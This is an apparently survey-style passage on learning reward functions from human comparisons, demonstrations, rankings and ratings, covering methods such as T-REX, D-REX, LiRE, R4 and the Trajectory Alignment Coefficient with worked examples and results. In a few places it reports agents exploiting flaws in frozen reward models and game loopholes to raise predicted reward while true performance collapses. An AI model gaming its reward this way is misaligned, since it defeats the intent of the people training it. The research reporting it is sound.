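Christiano and colleagues adjusted the basic loss by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05 and limits the effect of a careless answer. If the model scores A five points below B and the judge picks A, the gradient on the score difference has magnitude 0.99 under the plain loss but only 0.11 under the adjusted one. They also trained an *ensemble* of three reward models on different random samples of the labels, rescaled their outputs and averaged them. Rescaling does not harm the ranking, because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the reward's zero point. The researchers prioritized labeling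 pairs on which the three models disagreed, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. Contractors who knew little about the method judged the agent's behaviour. For comparison, a program also judged it according to the hidden reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from the program, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave positive values to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, as in the corridor example.

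Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 of the program's labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, but on Breakout and Space Invaders the program's labels never matched it. Human labels, 5,500 per game, usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and on Q*bert the agent trained on them did not get past the first level. Enduro is the most relevant game for sparse reward, because a car scores by overtaking others and random driving rarely overtakes anything. The standard algorithm learned little from the true score. The human judges rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels did better. However, each result with human judges comes from a single training run.

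The human work took between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and the judges saw less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time.

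They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When the reward model trained only on clips from the beginning of training, it captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. This is the same problem as walking back and forth in the corridor. On the robotics tasks, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting each clip's true total reward, probably because the totals varied so much. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

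### Adding demonstrations

The human judge can only compare clips of what the agent does, so if every clip shows aimless wandering, the comparisons reveal little about the task. Ibarz and colleagues identified this as one of two weaknesses in the 2017 method. The other is that a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

*Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* combined comparisons with demonstrations. An expert player recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these, then entered the usual loop of comparisons and reward learning, with up to 6,800 labels. In one version, the system also created labels automatically by pairing each of the agent's early clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better. In most experiments, a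 program judged the other comparisons in place of a person.

Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels it had. With demonstrations, automatic labels and the full set of comparisons, it scored about 3,000 on Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 on Private Eye. The same learning algorithm with demonstrations and the true reward scored 4,640 and 42,500. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. But the agent still played Montezuma's Revenge far worse than the expert, who averaged 33,220.

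Human judges did clearly worse than the program on three games, partly because they made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. These mistakes did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Another reason was that the judges tried to guide the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips that seemed to explore in a promising direction, which produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. The opposite happened in Enduro in 2017, so human shaping can't be relied on to solve exploration.

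Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. When a judge kept giving feedback during training, the researchers saw this happen only temporarily.

### Beating the best demonstration

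Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) then introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX needs only a ranked set of demonstrations, all of which may be poor. It fits a reward model to the ranking once, then uses that model to train an agent without further feedback from a judge.

Earlier methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations mostly look for one that makes the demonstrations close to optimal, so the agent ends up about as good as the demonstrator. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies that requirement perfectly, but it does poorly on the ranking loss because it gives each demonstration in a pair a 0.5 probability of being the better one. To reduce the loss, the model must learn a reward that increases from worse demonstrations to better ones, and an agent may then be able to increase it further. For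 example, if the robot runs faster in the higher-ranked demonstrations, the model can learn to reward speed, and the agent can run faster than in any of them.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from a partly trained agent. Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, so T-REX cuts the demonstrations into clips of 50 to 100 observations and gives each clip the rank of its source. This produces thousands of labels, though many are wrong because a poor demonstration can contain a good moment. In most games, the clip from the better demonstration also had to start at least as late as the other clip. This rule improved results, but it adds an assumption, absent from the ranking, that later states are better.

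T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It also worked with imperfect rankings. When paid online workers ranked the demonstrations from video, they agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. Ranking the demonstrations by when the partly trained agent produced them, which assumes the agent improved with practice, often worked about as well as the true ranking.

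The method failed on tasks with several stages. It scored 0 on Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235, and 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where a novice human had scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues point out that these games require navigating a maze and balancing several objectives. A high score doesn't prove that the reward model is good, either. On Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the agent did well because it found a repeatable trick that was in none of the demonstrations.

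### Rankings made from noise

Someone still has to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed that requirement with D-REX, which works as follows:

1. Train a policy to imitate a few unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the policy with noise, so that it takes a random action with probability ε. Repeat this for several values of ε from almost 0 up to 1.
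3. Rank every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more noise.
4. Fit a reward model to this ranking with the T-REX loss, and train a new agent on it.

If a feature becomes rarer as noise increases, the loss gives it a positive reward. A feature that is equally common at every noise level cancels out, like the shared steps in the corridor.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also analysed why rankings narrow down the reward so quickly. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. If the comparisons were random, each would halve the remaining possibilities on average, and seven would eliminate about 99% of them. Brown and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample comparisons at random like this in practice, and use noise as a substitute.

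The table compares the two methods on Atari. The methods used different demonstrations, so each method's score is comparable only with its own best demonstration. Each score is the best of three training runs, which overstates both methods' typical performance.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
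| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots, making eight tasks out of nine. Its Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game. Because noisy policies tend to die early, the reward model might have learned only to reward survival, so Brown, Goo and Niekum trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. D-REX did better than this agent in every game except Pong.

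The method depends on noise making behaviour steadily worse. This was roughly true in the tasks tested, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that it may not hold in more complex ones. It also criticises both T-REX and D-REX for training the agent on a fixed reward, which may be unreliable in states absent from the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues' results with frozen reward models support the second criticism.

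### What current methods keep and change

The loss has barely changed. Wang and colleagues still add up the predicted rewards over each segment, convert the difference between the two totals into a Bradley–Terry probability and minimise the cross-entropy. *UBP2* (2026) uses the same model and focuses on choosing informative questions when the judge has time for only a few. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a common variant that divides the returns by a constant, the *temperature*, which sets how much they must differ before the preference becomes nearly certain.

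The source of the labels has changed more. Wang and colleagues collect human preferences on some robot tasks and transfer them to new ones by matching pairs of trajectories that play similar roles. They report that this performs as well as or better than methods trained on real human labels for the new tasks. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) gets its labels from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. It still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, and it tests both Bradley–Terry and the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings.

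Some methods give up the loop because the agent cannot gather new experience safely or easily. In *offline* learning, the reward model assigns a reward to every step in a fixed dataset, and a standard algorithm learns a policy from that data alone. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies the loss to hospital records, where researchers cannot try a half-trained policy on patients and ask a judge about the result. It fits a reward that scores the trajectories of stable patients above those of patients who went into shock. Physical robots are an intermediate case. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) builds on the 2017 method but notes that PPO, which works well in simulation, needs too many attempts to be practical on a real robot.

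Krack and colleagues apply the loss to individual states instead of trajectories. They take pairs of states from 24 simulated robot tasks, label them using each task's existing reward function, and train a small network on top of a frozen vision model to predict from camera images which state has the higher reward. The network ranks more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differ by 6% to 70% of the full range. Because the labels compare individual states, the network doesn't have to infer which part of a trajectory determined its ranking, but generating the labels requires a dense reward function.

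For language models, the reward model usually reads a whole response and outputs a single score at the final token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The loss is the same, but there is no sum over steps, so comparisons don't spread credit across the response as they do in the corridor, and the learner again receives one reward at the end.

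## What do full rankings and ratings add to single comparisons?

A single comparison yields little information for the time a judge spends on it. The judge watches two clips and gives one of two answers, which provides at most one bit. Five clips can be ranked in 120 orders, so a ranking of five provides up to log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, and it implies an answer for each of the ten pairs. The ten answers together provide less than ten bits because some follow from others if the judge is consistent.

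Ranking several clips gives more information than comparing two, but it is also more work for annotators, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Researchers have therefore tried to get the same benefits with less human effort by assembling rankings from ordinary comparisons, having an AI model produce them, or having people rate one clip at a time.

### The Plackett–Luce model

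The usual model of rankings, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. If the judge ranks K trajectories from τ₁ (best) to τ_K (worst), the probability of that ranking is the product, over k from 1 to K, of

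exp R(τ_k) / (exp R(τ_k) + exp R(τ_{k+1}) + … + exp R(τ_K)).

With two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the reward model gives A, B and C returns of 2, 1 and 0. The probability that the judge picks A first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665. The probability that the judge then picks B over C is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.731. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and the loss is −ln 0.486 = 0.721.

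A simpler method, called *rank-breaking*, splits the ranking into pairs and adds up the ordinary pairwise losses. Here the losses are 0.313 for A over B, 0.313 for B over C and 0.127 for A over C, which total 0.753. This treats the three comparisons as independent, although they come from one ranking. A judge who made each comparison independently, with the probabilities these losses imply, would produce a cycle about 13% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking.

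Despite this, the two losses lead to similar updates. In the example, the Plackett–Luce loss raises A's return by 0.335 and B's by 0.024, and lowers C's by 0.359, all multiplied by the learning rate. Rank-breaking raises A's return and lowers C's by 0.388 each, and leaves B's unchanged.

Plackett–Luce is convenient for ordering many options at once. *HALO* (2025) uses it to learn a reward for robot navigation from ranked lists of possible actions, which avoids comparing every pair of actions at every time step.

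### What theory predicts

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the full Plackett–Luce likelihood and rank-breaking. They assumed that judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward as the number of rankings grows, and the full likelihood gives more precise estimates once there is enough data. For limited data, their guarantee for the full likelihood is weaker because its error bound grows with the square of K, the number of items in each ranking, but they think this is because the proof is loose.

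In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2025), Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can reduce the number of judgments needed, provided the trajectories are informative. But they found that rank-breaking was faster to compute and worked better in practice than the full likelihood on the same rankings. Rank-breaking also depends less on the exact model of the judge. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) extends it to a much broader family of models, in which the judge sees each item's value with some random error.

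Showing the judge more items doesn't help if the judge names only the winner. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that finding a nearly best item from winners alone takes about as many queries with large sets as with pairs, but fewer if the judge ranks the top few items in each set. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds that, with winners alone, larger sets are also no faster than pairs for recovering a whole ranking.

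Even the predicted benefit of full rankings may come partly from the model's assumptions. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that Plackett–Luce treats pairs with no item in common as independent, even within one ranking. Suppose a judge ranks six clips, three copies of A and three of B. The model treats this as three independent comparisons of A with B, but a person would presumably rank all the copies of A above the copies of B, or all of them below. People also struggle to rank long lists, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask about no more than seven options.

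### Building a ranking from comparisons

An algorithm can build a ranking from a judge's comparisons of two clips at a time. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, which has two versions. The sequential version compares each new clip with the previous one. If clip 2 beats clip 1 and clip 3 beats clip 2, then clip 3 must also beat clip 1, so the algorithm adds that pair to the training data. But if clip 4 loses to clip 3, the algorithm can't infer how clip 4 compares with clips 1 and 2. The root version compares each new clip with the best one so far, which produces more implied pairs.

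*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, which builds a complete ranked list of clips by *binary insertion*. The judge compares a new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. A tie ends the search, and the new clip joins the group it tied with. Placing a clip in a list of seven groups takes at most three comparisons, and a list of 15 takes at most four. Sorting 16 clips without ties therefore takes at most 49 comparisons and gives 120 ranked pairs. Using 49 comparisons on separate pairs would give only 49 ranked pairs but cover 98 clips.

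The table shows what each method gets from 100 comparisons. The SeqRank figures are theoretical averages for clips in random order, and the LiRE ones come from the LiRE paper's experiments and include ties.

| Method | Different clips | Pairs for training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 200 | 100 |
| SeqRank, sequential | 101 | about 139 |
| SeqRank, root | 101 | about 192 |
| LiRE | about 47 | about 1,130 |

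The reward model is therefore trained on more pairs but fewer situations. The extra pairs also add less than their number suggests, because any reward model that ranks A above B and B above C already ranks A above C. They do change the size of the learned rewards, since training on all three pairs pushes A and C further apart than clips that are adjacent in the ranking. Choi and colleagues argue that this captures the relative strength of preferences, but it can do so only roughly, because clips with true returns of 0, 1 and 100 produce the same ranked list as clips with returns of 0, 99 and 100.

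On six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with a program judging the clips, SeqRank's root version had an average success rate of 82%, compared with 66% for separate pairs. The sequential version reached only 67%. On a real robot arm that had to place a block, 800 comparisons gave success rates of 34% with separate pairs, 41% with the sequential version and 51% with the root version. Hwang and colleagues also asked human participants to rate their satisfaction with each method from 1 to 5. Separate pairs averaged 2.2, the sequential version 3.0 and the root version 3.9. Participants said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite so far.

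### How much LiRE's lists help

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on eight Meta-World tasks in the offline setting. They collected new data because agents can do well on some popular offline datasets even when the reward is wrong, and they checked that zero, random and reversed rewards gave poor results on the new data. For each task, a program used the true reward to make 500 comparisons between 25-step clips.

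LiRE also changes the preference model. Instead of the Bradley–Terry probability, it uses R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), with all rewards positive. This *linear* version exaggerates differences between the best clips. The table shows average success rates across the eight tasks, by the number of passes over the training data:

| | Separate pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 300 passes | 40% | 46% |
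| Linear, 300 passes | 54% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry, 5,000 passes | 57% | 75% |
| Linear, 5,000 passes | not reported | 81% |

Training on the true reward gave 86%. In the main experiments, which used 300 passes, the ranked lists added only about 5 points unless LiRE also used the linear model. With longer training, the lists added about 18 points under Bradley–Terry too. Part of LiRE's advantage may come from more training, because each pass over a ranked list can include about 11 times as many pairs.

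With the linear model and 300 passes, SeqRank averaged 62%, between separate pairs and LiRE. Having less varied clips seems to have done LiRE little harm. By default, it starts a new list after 100 comparisons to keep some variety, but a single list of 500 comparisons did slightly better on the two tasks where Choi and colleagues varied this limit.

Choi and colleagues also trained on the lists with a *listwise* loss, which scores ten clips at once. The pairwise loss averaged 75% with 500 comparisons and 83% with 1,000, while the listwise loss averaged 67% and 70%. With 500 comparisons, almost all of the difference came from one button-pressing task, where the pairwise loss reached 79% and the listwise loss 18%. This wasn't a direct test of Plackett–Luce either. To save computation, the listwise loss used only each clip's probability of coming first, and it matched those probabilities to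 evenly spaced scores that the researchers had assigned to the ranks.

LiRE's advantage depends on the judge making fine distinctions. When the program declared more ties, performance fell, and on one task it dropped to about the level of separate pairs. With sparse reward, a judge who looks only at success sorts the clips into two tied groups. Labelling each clip as a success or failure then gives the same information as the full ranking, so binary insertion adds nothing. A ranked list is more useful if the judge can also recognise partial progress.

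The only human test used 200 comparisons per method, all by one of the paper's authors, on a single task. Under Bradley–Terry, the success rate was 78% with LiRE and 38% with separate pairs. LiRE's comparisons are harder to divide among several judges, because each one depends on the answer to the previous one. LiRE also assumes transitivity, and one wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong half of the list and create many false pairs. But when the program gave wrong answers at random, up to 30% of the time, LiRE's performance fell less than that of separate pairs.

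### Rankings from a vision-language model

An AI model can rank several images in one query without getting tired. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri and colleagues tested whether this helps on three Meta-World tasks, using the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna. The robot first explored without a reward. Then, after each new attempt, the system drew images at random from the robot's experience and sent the model four queries, 728 over the whole run. Each query showed three, four or five images, and the model had to rank all of them by progress on the task.

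The researchers trained one set of reward models with the Plackett–Luce loss and another by rank-breaking. They compared both with two methods that show the vision-language model two images at a time. One asks directly which image is better. The other, RL-VLM-F, first asks for a written analysis and therefore needs twice as many queries. The table gives the average final success rate over five runs:

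| Method | Drawer open | Door close | Button press | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Plackett–Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Plackett–Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| Rank-breaking, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| Rank-breaking, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| Rank-breaking, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
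| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |

The rankings of five images implied ten times as many pairs as the single comparisons but did not clearly improve performance. Plackett–Luce beat rank-breaking in only three of the nine matched comparisons. The largest difference in its favour, on the button task with five images, had a p-value of 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that on each task at least one ranking size was competitive with the other methods, but choosing the best of three sizes afterwards gives Plackett–Luce three chances to do well. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

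The choice of images may matter more than the loss. The prompt required a complete ranking even when the images differed only subtly, and random images often show nearly the same scene. In a small follow-up on the drawer task, the system made one query of three images after each attempt instead of four. Plackett–Luce succeeded 27% of the time over three runs with random images, and 93% of the time with images chosen to show different stages of the task.

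### Rating one clip at a time

A judge can also give each clip a rating, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". If a judge sorts 100 clips into five equal groups, watching each clip only once, the ratings imply an order for 4,000 pairs. Ratings also show whether a clip is good in absolute terms, whereas a comparison of two terrible clips shows at best that they are equally good. However, clips with the same rating remain unordered.

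Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), introduced by White and colleagues in 2024, treats ratings as categories. It divides the range of possible returns into intervals and trains the reward model to put each trajectory in the interval that matches its rating. But its loss pulls all trajectories with the same rating towards the middle of their interval, although some may be better than others.

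Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the ratings. Their method, R4, works as follows:

1. Number the ratings from 0 (worst) to n − 1 (best), and draw one trajectory with each rating.
2. Compute each trajectory's discounted return under the reward model.
3. Rank the returns, with 0 for the lowest.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

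For example, suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3.

Ordinary ranks would not work with gradient descent, because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank the same. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the returns. Returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, but their soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. Less smoothing brings the soft ranks closer to the ordinary ones.

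### What R4's guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues proved that R4's loss is *complete* and *minimal*. The reward functions that minimise it are exactly those that give every trajectory in the dataset a higher return than every trajectory with a lower rating. "Complete" means that the loss excludes none of these functions, and "minimal" means that it admits no others. The theorem makes three assumptions:

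- The judge has a fixed reward function and rates without error, so that each rating covers a range of returns.
- The reward model is able to represent the judge's reward function.
- The soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks. A second theorem relaxes this to allow small errors.

To prove this, first suppose that a reward function orders the ratings correctly. Its ranks then match the ratings in every draw, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every possible draw, the ranks always match the ratings. Since any two trajectories with different ratings appear together in some draw, the reward function must order them correctly. RbRL has no such guarantee, and its loss can exclude even the judge's own reward function.

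The theorem shows that R4 uses all the information in the order of the ratings, but this information may not be enough to produce a useful reward. Suppose a judge rates every success in the corridor 1 and every failure 0. The progress reward with the wrong sign ranks successes above failures, so it minimises the loss, even though it steers an unsuccessful agent away from the key. A third rating for failures that found the key would rule this reward out. The guarantee also covers only the trajectories in the dataset, not the new ones the agent produces.

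When judges make mistakes, R4 fits its predictions to each trajectory's average rating, so occasional errors are harmless as long as better trajectories still get higher ratings on average. In one simulated task, Kharyal and colleagues moved a random selection of ratings up or down by one. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings changed as RbRL did with 10% changed.

### R4's results

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and with three methods that learn from comparisons, PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. They used six simulated movement tasks in which the agent keeps getting feedback as it learns. A program supplied the ratings and comparisons from the true reward. The table shows average final returns over five runs:

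| Task | Best comparison method | RbRL | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 627 | 77 | 737 |
| Walker, standing | 293 | 239 | 594 |
| Cheetah, running | 502 | 111 | 748 |
| Quadruped, walking | 142 | 438 | 501 |
| Quadruped, running | 215 | 467 | 451 |
| Humanoid, standing | 30 | 5 | 537 |

R4 beat every comparison method on all six tasks. Kharyal and colleagues also checked how well the learned rewards agreed with the true ordering of trajectories on three tasks, and R4's agreed best on two of them. But some of the reported significance levels look too strong. On the walking task, they report p = 0.005 for the difference between 737 and 627. The standard deviations are close to 200, so a test that treated each run as one observation would give a p-value of about 0.4. The gap on the humanoid task is far too large to have this problem.

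All methods had the same feedback budget, but the budget counts one rated trajectory as equal to one compared pair. The comparison methods therefore required twice as many clips to be viewed, which makes R4's results more impressive if viewing time is the main constraint. However, the program sorted clips into as many as 17 rating categories without error. Such a rating can carry about four bits of information, compared with one for a comparison, and a person might not make such fine distinctions reliably.

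Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people, who rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They trained separate reward models for each person, using 100 ratings per task. Participants chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 categories, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 still did better than RbRL, with an average final return of −28 against −45 for the arm and 1,410 against 724 for the hopping robot. Participants rated their overall workload as low, at about 2 out of 7.

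The instructions probably helped, because they described which behaviours were better. For the hopping robot, for example, they ranked several hops above one hop, and one hop above standing briefly and then falling. The study also had no group that compared pairs, so it doesn't show that people teach an agent better with ratings than with comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues do cite White and colleagues, whose participants found rating less demanding than comparing and had more success with it. Combining several people's ratings is harder, because one person may give a 3 to behaviour that another gives a 6.

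## How is agreement between two orderings measured?

The simplest measure is *pair accuracy*, the share of a judge's comparisons that a reward function orders the same way as the judge. Guessing gives about 50%. Pair accuracy is best calculated on *held-out* pairs, which the reward model did not train on, because a large network can memorise its training pairs and still order new ones badly.

If the pairs come from a ranking, a strict test holds out whole trajectories, so that the model has seen neither member of a test pair. Holding out random pairs isn't strict enough, because some test pairs follow from the training pairs.

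Pair accuracy also needs a rule for ties. With sparse reward, the choice of rule can change the accuracy from 20% to 100%, as an example below shows.

### Kendall's tau and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Kendall's tau* compares two orderings of the same items. A pair is *concordant* if both orderings rank it the same way and *discordant* if they rank it in opposite ways. With P concordant pairs, Q discordant pairs and no ties,

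τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, τ = 2 × pair accuracy − 1, so a pair accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6.

Maurice Kendall published a version for orderings with ties, *tau-b*, in 1945. Muslimani and colleagues built the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) on it in 2025, to measure how far a reward function agrees with a person:

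TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. Pairs that both tie don't count. The first bracket is therefore the number of pairs the person ranks strictly, and the second is the number the reward function ranks strictly.

The self-driving example from earlier has four options, which make six pairs. The reward function disagrees with most people on one pair, ranking the risky policy above staying parked, so its TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. TAC weights every pair equally, so a reward function whose only error was on an unimportant pair would get the same score.

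The person doesn't have to compare every pair, because the formula works on whatever comparisons are available. It assumes that the person's preferences are transitive.

### Scoring a success-only reward

Suppose a person watches ten attempts at the corridor and ranks them strictly, with the single success first and nine failures below it. That makes 45 pairs. With only one success, the success-only reward orders the nine pairs that include it and ties the other 36, so

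TAC = 9 / √(45 × 9) = 0.447.

The reward function never ranks a pair in the opposite order from the person, but its score is less than half the maximum. The table compares it with three other reward functions.

| Reward function | Concordant | Discordant | Tied by the reward | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the person | 45 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures in the right order, success last | 36 | 9 | 0 | 0.600 |
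| Success-only | 9 | 0 | 36 | 0.447 |
| Success first, failures in reverse order | 9 | 36 | 0 | −0.600 |

Only nine of the 45 pairs include the success, so a reward function that ranks the success last scores higher than the success-only reward, although an agent that maximised it would avoid succeeding. TAC does penalise the reward function in the last row, which would encourage the wrong behaviour in an unsuccessful agent.

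Pair accuracy has the same problem. The success-only reward gets 20% if ties count as errors, 60% if each counts as half right, and 100% if they are excluded. The reward function that puts the success last gets 80% under all three rules.

The success-only reward's score also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If five of the ten attempts succeed, all with the same return, and the person ranks them above the failures, the score rises to 0.745. With one success in 100 attempts, it falls to 0.141. If no attempt succeeds, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A low TAC can therefore mean that a reward function orders attempts wrongly or merely that it gives most of them the same return, so reporting the discordant and tied pairs separately is more informative.

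Ties in the person's ranking have the same effect. If the person looks only at success and ties all nine failures, a reward function that ranks the success first and also distinguishes between the failures again scores 0.447. A neural network almost never gives two different trajectories exactly the same return, so 0.447 is about the best score a learned reward can get against such a ranking, even though the agent may need the extra distinctions in order to learn.

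### What else changes the score

Muslimani and colleagues proved that, in tasks that never end, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change TAC. The same is true of potential-based shaping, under the condition on starting states described earlier.

These guarantees don't fully hold when episodes differ in length. In the corridor with γ = 1, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step gives an eight-step success a return of 1.8 and a 20-step failure a return of 2.0, so the failure now ranks higher. Anyone who uses TAC on a task with a clear end should therefore check constant bonuses and penalties as carefully as any other part of the reward.

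The score also depends on which trajectories the person sees. If they all come from one part of the environment, TAC can't detect disagreements elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. To see how many are needed, they scored 54 reward functions on a small grid task, using 1,200 trajectories and then random subsets. The average rank correlation with the scores from all 1,200 was 0.83 for subsets of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for subsets of 25.

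Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a similar test in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, drawing random sets of 25 to 100 preferences from a total of 118. The average score stayed about the same across set sizes, as an average over many random samples should, but they take this as evidence that TAC is robust even with few preferences. A designer has only one sample, so the spread between samples matters more, and it shrank as the number of preferences grew. As a rough guide, if a reward function has a true TAC of 0.6 and there are no ties, its estimated TAC has a standard error of 0.16 with 25 independent pairs and 0.08 with 100. With 25 pairs, it is hard to distinguish from a reward function with a true TAC of 0.4.

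They also calculated TAC from clips, using the preferences experts had given for whole races of 2,040 to 12,407 steps. Clips of at least 500 steps gave scores similar to those for whole races, but shorter clips gave lower agreement with the experts.

### Distances between reward functions

Other measures compare a reward function with a known correct one instead of with a person. The best known is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues published in 2021. It first transforms both reward functions to remove any potential-based shaping, then calculates how strongly their rewards correlate over a chosen sample of steps. The correlation depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

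For example, the two chess rewards from earlier both give 0 for a loss and 10 for a win, but one gives 1 for a draw and the other gives 9. They rank the three outcomes identically, so Kendall's tau is 1, but the ordinary correlation between them is 0.65 if each outcome has equal weight. TAC would reveal the difference only if the comparisons also included a gamble.

EPIC can only be used when the correct reward function is already known, so it is useful for testing methods on benchmarks, but not for a designer whose only information is a person's preferences.

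### Two studies with practitioners

The 2025 and 2026 papers each tested whether TAC helps people design rewards. Each study had 11 participants who described themselves as reinforcement-learning practitioners.

The 2025 study used Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food and water in its corners. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps it spends without hunger. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which they understood to be an expert's, and chose the ready-made reward function that fitted the ranking better. Each participant did this four times under each of three conditions.

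| | Reward functions only | With TAC | With TAC and a chart of the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Average time | 661 seconds | 334 seconds | 393 seconds |

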